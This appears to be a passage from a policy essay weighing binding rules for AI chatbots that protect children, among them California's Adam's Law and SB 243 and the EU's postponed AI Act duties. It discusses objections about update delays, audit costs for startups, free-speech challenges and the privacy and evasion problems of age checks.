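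The same package postponed the AI Act's preventive duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European legislators thus acted on a widely seen harm while giving companies more time to prepare for less visible ones.

A law passed in reaction to events can still make companies act earlier. Adam's Law will require risk assessments even from companies that have never been sued, and its list of harms goes well beyond suicide. How much it improves on SB 243 will depend on whether prosecutors look for violations before someone dies. JCOTS expects enforcement to be difficult because attorneys general have few resources and many other consumer problems to handle.

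### Objections to binding rules

Checks before release can delay improvements. GPT-5 generally responded better to people in distress than GPT-4o, so a three-month wait for approval would have left users with the worse model for longer. Regulators could reduce these delays by letting companies add protections or return to an already assessed version immediately. Adam's Law has no waiting period and requires an extra audit only when risk to children increases. But an update can make a model safer in one way and more dangerous in another, so some useful updates would still be late.

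The American Innovators Network, a trade group, argued that the California bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. A $500,000 audit, for instance, would take 10% of the revenue of a company that earned $5 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that earned $500 million. California's revenue-based exemption addresses that objection, and companies can also use one assessment for several similar chatbots. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, as Character.AI shows, so an exemption based on the number of children who use a product would be better.

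*Free expression.* US courts may decide that a chatbot's replies are protected speech, or that users have a right to receive them. JCOTS recommends regulating design features instead of content, which should be easier to defend in court. California's limits on session length therefore look less open to challenge than its rules against flattery or claims of consciousness, which restrict what a chatbot says. If a court struck down the rules on what chatbots say, the rest of Adam's Law could survive. The law also expressly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which partly addresses the concern that companies will block useful conversations to avoid penalties.

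Age checks raise privacy concerns because they can mean collecting identity documents or face scans from adults as well as children. California's main method requires less data. Under a separate 2025 law, app stores and operating systems will pass on an age signal based on the age a parent declares for a child (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*). A chatbot company can also avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children, but many adults would dislike protections such as a two-hour daily limit.

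The less intrusive checks are also easier to evade. In a British study that Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children thought age checks were easy to bypass, about a third said they had done so, and more than a quarter of parents had let them. Fazlullah and colleagues reply that bars still check identity cards even though some teenagers use fake ones. That is a fair defence of imperfect checks, but because some children will get past them, a chatbot should respond safely to a distressed user whatever age the account shows.
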